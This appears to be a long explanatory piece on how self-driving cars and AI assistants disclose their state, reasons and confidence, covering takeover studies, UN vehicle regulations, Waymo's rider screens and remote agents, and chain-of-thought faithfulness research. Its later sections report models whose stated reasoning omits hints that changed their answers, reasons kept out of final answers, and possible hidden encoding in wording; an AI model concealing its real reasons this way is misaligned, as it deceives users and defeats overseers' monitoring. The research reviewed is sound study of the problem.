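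California has gone further. Since 2023, state law has prohibited manufacturers and dealers from naming or describing a partial automation feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think the car can drive itself. In December 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles ruled that Tesla had marketed its assistance systems deceptively under the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". Tesla then stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing there, and had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for criminal offences covering marketing that could make people think a car can safely drive itself when the authorities haven't approved it to do so.

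### Showing that the car is unsure

If a car can estimate its ability to keep driving, it could show the driver that estimate continuously instead of waiting until it needs the driver to take over. Tove Helldin and colleagues tested this in *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving* (2013). They put 59 Swedish drivers in a simulated car that drove itself through snow. One group saw a continuous display of the car's ability to keep driving, and the other didn't.

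On average, drivers with the display took over faster when needed, trusted the car less, and spent more time looking away from the road. They may have used the display to judge when it was safe to look away, which would make these results consistent with each other. Helldin and colleagues interpreted the lower trust as better calibrated. Lower trust alone doesn't show that, because a driver could also distrust a car that was coping well. But the faster takeovers suggest that the drivers were relying on the car more sensibly.

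The same result would be worrying in a Level 2 car, whose driver has to watch the road even when the display shows full confidence. A display that encourages her to look elsewhere undermines that supervision. The display also can't be more accurate than the car's estimate. The Ford's cruise control was following a rule when it disregarded stationary vehicles, and a gauge of sensor confidence might not have shown that.

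In a later simulator study, *Automation Transparency* (2019), Alexander Kunze and colleagues displayed the automation's uncertainty as an animated heartbeat with a number while people did a visual search task. Those who saw the display were better prepared for critical situations, took over more safely, and adjusted where they looked as the uncertainty changed. But it also added to their workload and interfered with the search task. This is a real drawback in a Level 3 car, whose main attraction is that its user can do something else.

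### How long a takeover takes

Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (2019). People took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over. They took longer if they were holding a device or doing something that required looking away from the road. They responded faster to a request they could hear or feel than to a purely visual one, which someone watching a film might miss.

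Many of those studies used urgent situations, in which people grab the wheel quickly. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton let 26 drivers take over at their own pace, with no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. A manufacturer that designs for the average driver will therefore give the slowest too little time. UN Regulation 157, an earlier set of rules for automated lane keeping, normally requires the car to wait at least 10 seconds after asking the driver to take over before it begins to stop by itself. At 130 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 360 metres in 10 seconds.

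A person holding the wheel also needs situation awareness before she is ready to drive. A bare "Take over" doesn't provide it. She can learn where to look and which way to move from "Take over: left lane closed in 400 metres".

### Saying how and why

Jeamin Koo and colleagues tested the content of such messages in *Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (2015). In their simulator, people drove a car that could brake automatically, and a voice spoke just before it did. The messages gave different information:

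| Message | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How the car is acting | "The car is braking" | Poor driving |
| Why it is acting | "Obstacle ahead" | Better driving, and drivers preferred it |
| Both | The car is braking because of an obstacle ahead | The safest driving, but more negative feelings, including anxiety |

The "how" message probably did badly because it announced something the driver was about to feel anyway, without telling her whether she had to do anything. "Obstacle ahead" gave her a reason to look at the road. Hearing both messages gave her the most complete account, but also more to take in just as the car was braking.

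If Koo and colleagues had measured only what drivers liked, they would have recommended the "why" message and missed the safest one. Anxiety still matters, because a driver who finds the voice stressful may turn it off and get no messages. A manufacturer could give the full message when a collision is possible and only the reason when the car slows for an ordinary bend. The experiment covered short drives in a simulator, so it can't show whether people get used to the fuller message over months of commuting.

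### What UN Regulation 171 requires the car to disclose

Regulation 171 came into force in September 2024, seven months after the San Antonio crash, and it doesn't bind manufacturers selling in the United States. As adopted in 2024, it requires an assistance system to inform or warn the driver about:

- whether the system is active or on stand-by
- a manoeuvre in progress, or one the system intends to make
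- anything the driver needs to do
- a limit the system has reached, and "a detected upcoming system boundary"
- failures that affect the system

These messages must be "unambiguous" and "timely" and must "not lead to confusion". They must also "actively encourage driver understanding" of what the system is doing, what it can do and what the driver must still do. The sign that assistance is on must be clearly distinguishable from the sign for any automated driving system in the same car, so that drivers don't confuse the two modes. When the car approaches a limit, the system must "inform the driver of this with appropriate lead time", though the regulation doesn't set a number of seconds.

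The word "detected" excludes limits that the system doesn't recognise and so can't announce. The regulation allows such limits if the manufacturer documents them and satisfies the approval authority that they don't make the system unsafe. Drivers have to learn about them from free information materials, which must explain the system's capabilities and limits in language that a non-technical reader can understand. The regulation's introduction acknowledges that nobody can guarantee that drivers will read or understand these materials. The Ford's 65 mph threshold would probably count as a detectable limit, so these rules might have required the car itself to disclose it.

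The regulation is more precise about inattention. The table shows the latest times at which a car travelling faster than 10 kilometres an hour must react if its driver looks away and doesn't look back. The distances assume a speed of 120 kilometres an hour.

| Time since she looked away | What the car must do by then | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask her to look at the road | 167 metres |
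| 8 seconds | Repeat the request more strongly, with sound or vibration | 267 metres |
| 13 seconds | Instruct her to take control immediately | 433 metres |
| 18 seconds | Begin bringing itself to a safe stop | 600 metres |

The first deadline is the same five seconds Ford used, so it wouldn't have produced an earlier alert in San Antonio. But the regulation also requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances away, the weakness the NTSB found in Ford's system. The rule lets a car treat a driver as attentive again after as little as a fifth of a second looking at the road, so a lot depends on how well each manufacturer deals with those repeated glances.

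Under the same rules, looking at the dashboard counts as looking away from the road. Every message the driver has to read therefore uses some of the attention it is meant to protect, which is a good reason to convey urgent information by sound or vibration and to keep text short.

### The new rules for automated driving

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted a framework for automated driving systems, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*. It consists of UN Regulation 185 and a matching global technical regulation, GTR 26, because countries belong to two different treaties on vehicle standards. Regulation 185 isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July that the regulation would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them objected within six months, so it can't come into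 force before the end of January 2027.

Each country decides how much of GTR 26 to put into national law. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley says the United States will almost certainly not adopt the text, but expects it to influence American regulators and manufacturers anyway.

One clause of the draft that Sidley quotes deals with mode confusion. When a user tries to switch on automated driving, the system "shall provide immediate feedback to indicate success or failure". Without this, someone could press the button, assume that the car had taken over, and pick up her phone while nobody was driving. The clause doesn't specify what the feedback should look like. The AAMVA, an association of American motor vehicle authorities, suggested considering a standard indicator worldwide. People who rent cars or own two different makes would then not have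 to learn a new set of icons for each.

The handover back to the driver is less settled. In autumn 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed a series of amendments, which the website GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The proposers point out that the adopted text doesn't clearly define when a handover started by the car begins, which matters because the driver's time to respond runs from that moment. Under their proposals, the car could tell the driver to get ready before that time starts.

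Once the handover began, the car would have to show a visual signal, along with sound or vibration, until the handover ended, and make the signal stronger if she didn't respond. It would also have to stop any film or game that was allowed only while the software was driving. She would have to be in a position to operate the controls, and the car would gradually reduce its own steering and braking as she took over. If she ran out of time, the car would call off the handover, try to reach a safer state, such as stopped on the hard shoulder, and promptly tell her what it had done and why. Without that message, a driver who grabbed the wheel late might not know whether she or the car was steering.

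Drivers may also need to show an insurer or a court afterwards whether they or the car was driving. Draft guidance for the new rules, excerpted in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, provides for the car's display to show when automated driving was switched on and off. The NTSB wants US regulators to require assistance systems to record comparable data. Investigators of the two Ford crashes couldn't tell from the cars' records whether the feature that adapts cruising speed to the speed limit had been on, because Ford had designed the cars not to record it.

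## A driverless taxi and its passenger

A passenger in a driverless taxi never gets a takeover request, because she has no part in the driving. But she still decides whether to get in, and during the trip she may wonder whether a hard stop was normal, or want to end the ride early or report a problem. Telling her that the car is braking for a cyclist may keep her from getting out in traffic, though it won't make the driving any safer.

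Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In its *Fully autonomous FAQs*, Waymo tells riders that they may notice more sudden braking than they are used to. A rider who knows this before her first trip is less likely to mistake a hard stop for a fault.

### What the screen shows

During the ride, she gets most of her information from a screen. According to Waymo (2019), the screen always shows a simplified view of what the sensors detect, with a short message when needed. If the car waits longer than usual at a crossing, she might read "yielding to pedestrians" and see where they are. Google Design's *Trusting Driverless Cars* adds that a sound sometimes accompanies the message, for example when the car brakes suddenly for something the passenger can't see.

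The designers built this display to reassure people. In IIT Institute of Design's *Designing for trust in urban systems with Ryan Powell of Waymo*, Powell, who led the work, said that its "cornerstone" was whether people would get into a self-driving car at all. His team drew pedestrians from the car's laser measurements because riders liked seeing arms and legs move. The team tried the same with other vehicles, but lasers reflect only off the sides that face the car, so the vehicles looked half-drawn, "almost like an error". The team worried that this would make riders doubt the technology, so it switched to plain blue rectangles.

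Showing the other vehicle as a rectangle is a fair simplification if the software has located it correctly. But a display that aims to prevent doubt could also hide when the software is unsure. The case for showing uncertainty is weaker than in a car with a driver, who could respond by watching the road more closely. A passenger could only worry or ask the car to pull over.

In 2026 Waymo introduced the Ojai, a vehicle built for taxi service. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) describes the vehicle's Calm Mode, which dims the screens and shows very little about the trip. Showing so little is reasonable because the rider chooses it, as long as urgent messages still get through.

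### When the car stops unexpectedly

A rider can tap "Pull over" in the app or on the car's screen, and the car looks for a safe place to stop. Waymo's *In-car features* also explains how to call support staff. If the car stops by itself and can't continue, an employee calls the rider, and another comes to drive her to her destination. The screen shows the driver's name, photograph and location, according to a Waymo help page. These details are useful because a stranger is about to unlock the doors and get into the driver's seat.

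On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out many of San Francisco's traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a traffic light that is out as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its regulators, that from about 5 pm the cars sent far more requests than usual, the answers took longer, and some cars stood still at junctions. Waymo suspended the service about an hour later.

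Between noon and 11 pm, the fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself, and some stops had other causes, such as congestion. On 9 January, Waymo had told the commission that its stoppage data were confidential. Three weeks later it released this figure but reserved the right to withhold similar ones. The commission also asked whether any of the stopped cars had passengers in them. Waymo described in general terms how it helps riders but didn't say whether any of the cars were carrying passengers.

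Waymo told the commission that it instructs riders in a stranded car to stay belted in their seats, but that they can use their own judgment about leaving. In November 2025, however, the help page listed only one exception to staying in the car, an urgent need to get out after a collision. Staying in the car is usually good advice at a busy junction, but someone who has sat in a motionless car for half an hour should know that she may leave.

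### The people who advise the car

The Waymo employees who answer the cars' requests, called remote assistance agents, have a smaller role than the worker who may steer a home robot. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a letter that they advise the cars but "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Only a team in the United States that handles crashes and other safety incidents can move a stopped car.

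Much of this became public because politicians asked. Markey wrote to seven companies on 3 February 2026. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer revealed that some of the agents work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Two weeks later, Waymo published *Advice, not control* on its website, reporting about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which were providing more than 400,000 rides a week. With roughly one agent for every 43 cars, agents can't be watching every trip closely. The figures don't show how often agents step in.

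Advice given to a driverless car can affect its passenger's safety. All seven companies told Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office says a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this.

Riders can learn from Waymo's post that remote agents exist, but they don't seem to be told when their own car is waiting for an agent or getting advice from one. On its help page about interrupted rides, Waymo explained that sometimes "the car just needs a moment to decide how to proceed". Neither that page nor the FAQs mention remote assistance, and Waymo's descriptions of its screen don't include a message about it.

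Waymo could show a message such as "Waiting for a Waymo employee to check this junction" whenever a car has stood still for more than, say, 20 seconds. The threshold would avoid announcing every request for human help. Most requests probably take seconds, and a passenger in an ordinary taxi doesn't expect to hear about every call between the driver and the office. During the blackout, though, "a moment to decide" would have given riders the wrong idea of the delay. A rider who knew that her car was in a queue for a human answer could have judged better whether to wait or walk.

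Riders also need to know what the company can see. Waymo says in its privacy policy that it records video inside the car during trips, but audio only when a rider calls Support or turns on the microphones. According to *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026), Waymo disabled a car and alerted the police in July 2026 while two 15-year-olds inside were allegedly drinking alcohol and firing toy guns from it. Waymo tells riders in its FAQs that it may use cameras to check that they follow its rules, but not that it may stop the car and call the police. Even someone who thinks Waymo was right to do this might want to know about the possibility before getting in.

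### When the car should speak

A passenger who is reading or watching a film won't see a message on the car's screen, so the car may have to speak to her. *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) tested how often a car should speak. The study put 41 people in the passenger seat of a virtual car and had them watch the road, do a phone task with regular breaks, or watch a video on the phone. In one version of the ride, a recorded voice described each of six events as it happened. In the other, the voice spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, as the researchers had decided beforehand. The table gives average ratings on seven-point scales, first for the voice that always spoke and then for the selective one.

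| Event | Rider's activity | Selective voice | Felt like an interruption | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 3.68 → 1.49 | 4.71 → 2.39 |
| Work zone | Watching the road | Silent | 3.90 → 1.63 | 3.85 → 2.51 |
| Emergency vehicle | Phone task | Spoke at once | 1.90 → 2.46 | 5.88 → 5.93 |
| Later arrival time | Phone task | Waited | 4.02 → 2.56 | 3.98 → 4.22 |
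| Blocked drop-off point | Video | Waited | 4.34 → 2.51 | 5.10 → 4.78 |
| Mild slowdown | Video | Silent | 4.39 → 2.20 | 3.56 → 2.44 |

Overall, the interruption rating fell from 3.71 to 2.14 with the selective voice, while trust in its decisions about when to speak barely changed (4.95 to 4.96). Usefulness fell from 4.51 to 3.71 because of the events the voice left out. Delaying messages made them less intrusive without significantly reducing their usefulness. A 20-second delay is usually acceptable for a passenger whose drop-off point is blocked, but not for a driver who has to take the wheel.

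Average trust held steady, but riders disagreed about how much the car should say. People who already trusted self-driving cars tended to prefer the selective voice, and people who didn't tended to prefer hearing about everything. For the second group, a message about a pedestrian they could already see confirmed that the car had noticed him too. One participant said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". Several suggested, as a compromise, that the car briefly acknowledge an important event and leave the details for later. A setting that lets riders choose how much they hear would also help, since a nervous first-time passenger and a daily commuter want different amounts of information.

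All the participants were between 19 and 30, and 33 of them had no experience of automated vehicles. The researchers also told them what to do at each moment, so the voice system never had to detect whether they were busy. A real car would probably need a camera to do that, and some passengers would rather be interrupted than monitored.

### What passengers want to ask

A car that speaks only when its designers expect a question will leave some of people's questions unanswered. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) collected more than 300 questions by showing 17 people six short driving videos and letting them type questions to the car. Two videos were uneventful, two showed near-crashes and two showed crashes. A researcher secretly wrote the car's answers. Participants believed the car was driving itself, but the videos showed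 human drivers.

| Purpose of the question | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learn about the car's surroundings and condition | 15.5% | "Are your sensors working?" |
| Check a theory about what happened | 18.5% | "Did the rain affect your braking ability?" |
| Challenge a decision | 18.5% | "What made you think it was safe to go over the speed limit?" |
| Rebuild trust after an incident | 23.9% | "Was anyone hurt?" |
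| Learn what the car can do and how it works | 23.3% | "Can you normally see what the road signs say?" |

People asked few questions about the uneventful drives. After a crash or near-crash, they wanted the car to explain its actions, and an answer typically led to three or four follow-up questions. A message such as "yielding to pedestrians" answers only the simplest of these questions.

The researchers then replaced the hidden human with a language model and divided 83 people into four groups. One group saw only the videos. The second could ask questions, the third read a prepared explanation of each incident, and the fourth read the explanation and could then ask questions. On a quiz about the incidents, the median score was 65.1 for both groups that read the explanation, 58.3 for the group that could only ask questions, and 56.7 for the group that saw only the videos. On a second quiz,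 about self-driving cars in general, the group that had both the explanation and the chance to ask questions scored 68 and the other three each scored 64, a difference that was only marginally significant.

The combination therefore did best across the two quizzes, but the ability to ask questions did not measurably improve people's understanding of the incidents. The quiz also favoured the prepared text, because the researchers drew both from the same expert notes. The result still makes sense, because only 42 per cent of the questions from people without a prepared text concerned the incident they had just watched. Someone who didn't notice the car behind is unlikely to ask about it. After an incident, a car should volunteer the main facts and then take questions.

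The model's accuracy depended on the information it had been given. On questions about the incident, where it could draw on the expert notes, it was right 95 per cent of the time. On other questions, it was right 61 per cent of the time in one group and 48 per cent in the other. The model was a version of GPT-3. A current model would know far more about self-driving cars in general, but it would still need a record of the incident to say what had happened.

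### An assistant that talks but doesn't drive

Riders in Waymo's Ojai vehicles can now use Gemini, Google's AI model. Google announced this on 19 August in *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026). After pressing a button, riders can ask for a cooler cabin, a nearby coffee shop or the history of a monument. Gemini can also give the destination and arrival time, according to Alvarez's *Waymo adds Gemini for all riders and reveals custom 5nm chip* (2026). It can pass on a request to pull over, but otherwise has no control over the car's movement or route. Waymo adds that Gemini has no access to real-time driving data.

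In late 2025, Jane Manchun Wong found some of the rules for an earlier version of the Gemini assistant in the code of Waymo's app. The document, published in Wong's *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here's the System Prompt*, is more than 1,200 lines long. The assistant had to distinguish itself from the Waymo Driver, the company's name for its driving software. If a rider asked "How do you see the road?", Gemini had to reply that the Waymo Driver uses lasers, cameras and radar, and never claim to see anything itself.

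Another rule required Gemini to say when it couldn't find information instead of inventing an answer. Likewise, if it failed to turn on the cabin lights, it had to say that it was having trouble and direct the rider to the screen. The same rule could help customer-service agents that report refunds they never made.

The rules on driving were stricter. Gemini was forbidden to "speculate on, explain, confirm, deny, or comment on" what the car was doing or any reported accident. It had to make a general statement instead that Waymo puts safety first. If a nervous rider said another vehicle seemed close, the sample answer was that the Waymo Driver "is designed to maintain a safe distance from everything it sees".

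Waymo hasn't confirmed most of these rules for the assistant it released. When the document came out, a spokeswoman told TechCrunch that such features "may or may not come to our rider experience".

| Early version | Released version |
|---|---|
| Gemini is separate from the Waymo Driver | Confirmed, though not the rule about how Gemini must speak of itself |
| Never invent missing data | Not confirmed |
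| Don't discuss driving or incidents; reassure the rider | Not confirmed |
| Can't stop the car; direct the rider to the "Pull over" button | Changed: Gemini can request a pullover |

The ban on guessing is sound for a reason beyond Waymo's wish to avoid embarrassment. Suppose the car brakes hard and the rider asks why. The driving software may have detected a cyclist behind a parked van, heard a siren, or mistaken a plastic bag for an obstacle. Gemini receives the same question and trip details in all three cases, so its answer can't depend on which one occurred. If it says the car braked for a cyclist and that happens to be true, the answer is still a guess rather than a faithful explanation, because Gemini received no information about the process that led to the braking. Without that information, a better language model would only make the wrong guesses more convincing.

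The scripted reassurance is harder to defend. The rider would hear the same sentence whether the car had kept its distance or nearly hit something, so it gives her no information about what worried her. If Gemini says "I can't comment," she also can't tell whether it lacks the information or isn't allowed to share it. A more honest reply would be that Gemini has no data about the driving, that the screen may show why the car braked, and that Support can take a report.

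Waymo could also give the assistant the data. *What's Happening* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which GPT-4 receives information from a simulated car's driving system. The prototype stays silent while the car drives steadily, announces turns, and gives a reason for sudden manoeuvres, such as "Pedestrian ahead, stop and wait." Riders' trust rose by more than 8 per cent on average, though that doesn't show the reasons were right. The driving software would have to send the reason for braking as well as the fact that it braked, or the language model would still have to guess. The feed would be one-way, so it wouldn't let the assistant control the car.

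### When the car drives well and explains badly

A wrong explanation can make people think worse of good driving. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people videos of a simulated self-driving car in situations such as slowing for a pedestrian in fog. Each person saw nine situations three times. The car drove identically each time, but its explanation was either correct, right about what the car was doing but wrong about why, or wrong about both. For example, if the car slowed for the pedestrian but said it was slowing for a red light, it would be wrong only about the reason.

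Kaufman (2025), in *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*, found that people's average confidence in the car's driving was 5.16 when its explanations were correct, 3.68 when the reason was wrong and 2.84 when the whole explanation was wrong. With either kind of error, people also felt less comfortable relying on the car and were more eager to take control. The errors had a stronger negative effect in situations that seemed more dangerous.

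The study's design probably enlarged these differences, because seeing the same scene with three different explanations makes a mistake easy to notice. Participants were also watching closely, whereas a passenger looking at her phone might believe a wrong explanation. Their average age was under 24, and none was in a moving car.

Participants had a sensible reason for the effect on ratings of the driving, which Kaufman and colleagues call surprising. If a car announces a red light where there is only a pedestrian, a passenger may well conclude that it has misread the road and stopped for the wrong reason. That is reasonable when the driving software produces the explanation, but it would be a mistake in an Ojai, where Gemini could misdescribe a junction that the Waymo Driver had handled perfectly. Fluent answers from Gemini are equally poor evidence that the car drives well. Riders can avoid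 both errors only if they know that Gemini and the Waymo Driver are separate systems, so Gemini should tell them this when they first ask about the driving.

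## Whether an agent's stated reasons and confidence can be believed

When a passenger asks Gemini why the car braked, the answer is a guess, because a separate program does the driving. Even when the same network produces both an answer and the explanation for it, the explanation may not describe how the model reached the answer, because the model writes it the way it writes everything else, by predicting suitable text.

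Many current models also write out their working before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and an operator may show the user all of it, a summary, or none of it. It reads like a person thinking a problem through, so a user could easily take it for a record of how the model decided.

### Planting a hint

Nobody can look up a model's true reasons to compare them with the stated ones. Researchers get around this by planting a reason themselves.

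In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether a model's chain of thought mentions a hint that changed its answer. They asked the model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switched from B to C, the hint had very probably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned using the hint. They ignored questions on which the hint had no effect.

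When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time, on average across six kinds of hint. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that acknowledged it, so a long explanation isn't a sign of honesty. The researchers also trained a model in settings where following a planted hint earned it a reward. It learned to follow the hint almost every time, but in most of these settings its reasoning mentioned doing so in less than 2 per cent of cases.

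Ordinary users give hints without meaning to. Someone who asks an assistant whether her rash might be eczema has suggested an answer. If the assistant agrees because she suggested eczema, but gives only medical reasons, she will think it reached that opinion independently.

### Results for newer models

The original figures come from models that developers have since replaced. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 newer or comparable open-weight models, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models didn't reliably acknowledge hints more often.

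The kind of hint mattered too. The table leaves out a sixth kind, which reordered the options and seldom changed an answer.

| What the hint told the model | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question listed this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this option | 77.7% |
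| Someone had obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The first two rows have the lowest rates and are the closest to everyday use, where an assistant may have notes from earlier chats and a user may mention what her doctor thinks.

The rise from 25 to 70 per cent in a year does not show that models improved by that much. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in Anthropic's test and 74.8 per cent in Young's later one. Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made them easier to acknowledge, and the model may have changed between the tests. The score also depends on how acknowledgement is judged. A method that began by searching for telltale words found that 97.3 per cent of the reasoning influenced by the professor acknowledged him. When a language model judged whether the answer depended on the professor's view, the figure was 53.9 per cent. Reasoning can mention the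 professor in passing and then present the conclusion as the model's own work.

*CRoS* (2026) uses a stricter version of the test. It hints at wrong answers, and only in questions that the model has already answered correctly without a hint, so a switch is harder to attribute to the model's confusion. The questions are also open-ended, because an uncertain model may pick the hinted answer by chance from four options but is unlikely to produce the same wrong answer unprompted when it can write anything.

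Most public evidence about the strongest commercial models comes from their developers. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October. Anthropic's audits still find unfaithful reasoning in its latest models, though less of it in the more powerful ones. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, suggest that its reasoning is less faithful than an earlier model's in some situations. OpenAI also reported that the model can complete many more tasks without writing out any reasoning, so less of its work has to appear in a chain of thought. Google DeepMind's safety reports don't systematically include faithfulness tests.

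The companies measure faithfulness in different ways, so these results can't be used to rank their models. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers publish scores from a full set of tests with each major release, and that outside evaluators get access to the raw reasoning so they can check the scores.

### Reasons that stay in the reasoning

These rates apply to the chain of thought, but most users read only the answer. A reason can appear in the chain of thought but not in the answer, just as the customer-service agent's private notes never reached the customer.

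*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared models' chains of thought with their answers in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4 per cent of them, only the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Both mentioned it in 32.4 per cent, and neither did in 11.8 per cent. The answer almost never mentioned a hint that was missing from the chain of thought.

Young found one of the widest gaps in GPT-OSS-120B, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download. The hint appeared in its reasoning 93 per cent of the time but never in its answers. These counts rely on keywords, so they are approximate. The models were also told to pick one option, not to explain themselves, and a short answer has little room for reasons. A user who asked a follow-up question might have learned more. Even so, an operator that shows only the final answer can't assume that important information in the reasoning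 will also appear there.

### What the hint test misses

The test is better at detecting false accounts than at confirming true ones. If a hint changed the answer and the reasoning doesn't mention it, the account has left out a cause. If the reasoning does mention the hint, the rest of it may still be wrong, because the researchers know only the one cause they planted. A model that acknowledges the influence of a professor's opinion may not acknowledge other influences, such as a brand name that appeared often in its training data. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time.

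Hints also detect only one kind of unfaithful reasoning, in which the model settles on an answer and then writes an argument to fit it. Davies and Bearman describe two others. A model may need to write something in order to calculate, even though the words don't describe the calculation. Researchers test for this by deleting or altering steps and checking whether the answers get worse, as they should if the steps matter. A model could also encode information in its choice of words that an ordinary reader wouldn't see. Researchers test for this by rewording the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning. If the model then does worse, the original wording carried information beyond that meaning.

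Models may also learn to shape their reasoning for whoever is reading it. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra can control the content of its chain of thought substantially better than its predecessors. A model would probably need this ability to mislead readers deliberately through its chain of thought, but the finding doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra uses it that way.

An agent's explanation of its behaviour can be useful even if it is incomplete. Davies and Bearman cite *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a study of 18 frontier models by Mayne and colleagues, which found that a model's explanations of itself help other language models predict what it will do. Users often want to make similar predictions, such as whether an assistant would give the same advice if their circumstances were slightly different. If people can use the explanations as well as those language models did, users can treat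 an assistant's stated reasons as useful evidence about its behaviour, though not as a complete list of causes.

### Confidence on ten questions

A user who can't be sure of an agent's stated reasons might settle for knowing how likely its answer is to be right. An agent's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right. For example, about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence should be correct.

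Suppose three assistants answer the same ten questions, and each gets six right.

| Assistant | Stated confidence | Correct answers | Brier score | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on all ten | 6 of 10 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 60% on all ten | 6 of 10 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| C | 100% on five, 20% on the other five | 5 of 5, then 1 of 5 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

Assistant A is overconfident by 30 percentage points. B is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which four answers are wrong. C is calibrated too, and its user knows which five answers to check.

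The Brier score reflects this difference. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, with a correct answer counting as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. For B, it is (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10, or 0.24. The ranking score, which researchers call AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A ranking score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

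*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports Brier scores for 15 frontier models. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. Several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than the benchmark's "calibrated-random" baseline, which seems to represent someone who guesses but states honest odds. So an assistant that is usually right can still be bad at judging when it is wrong.

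Small models, of the size that can run on a laptop, do worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they are right. As it writes, a language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the paper notes that the spread of these probabilities predicts errors substantially better than the percentage the model states. It also cites Miao and Ungar, who found that a model's internal signal of its accuracy is separate from the signal behind the confidence it expresses. Users can't see these internal signals, but an operator that runs its own model can calculate a confidence figure from the probabilities and display it in place of the stated one.

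Strong models can have some skill at predicting their own success, even on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and state its odds for each. They removed 13 after an audit and had it attempt the other 87. Its odds had a ranking score of 0.714, making them a useful but unreliable guide to where it would succeed. The ranking is enough for a mathematician deciding which attempt to pursue first, but a patient deciding whether to skip a doctor's appointment needs the percentage itself to be right.

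### "I'm not sure, but"

Most assistants express doubt in words instead of percentages. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such wording in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, in which 404 people answered medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant, perhaps because they suggest that the facts are in dispute, not that the answer may be wrong.

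Expressions of uncertainty help only if they appear on the answers that are more likely to be wrong. If an assistant adds them to every answer, its users will either distrust good answers or learn to ignore the warnings, as people do with a permanent notice that AI can make mistakes.

When a model's answer includes no phrase stating its confidence, people tend to trust the answer too much. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people who read a model's ordinary explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations increased their confidence even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people judged the accuracy of its answers better. An operator could do the same by calculating the model's confidence first and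 then making the model choose words that match it.

### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

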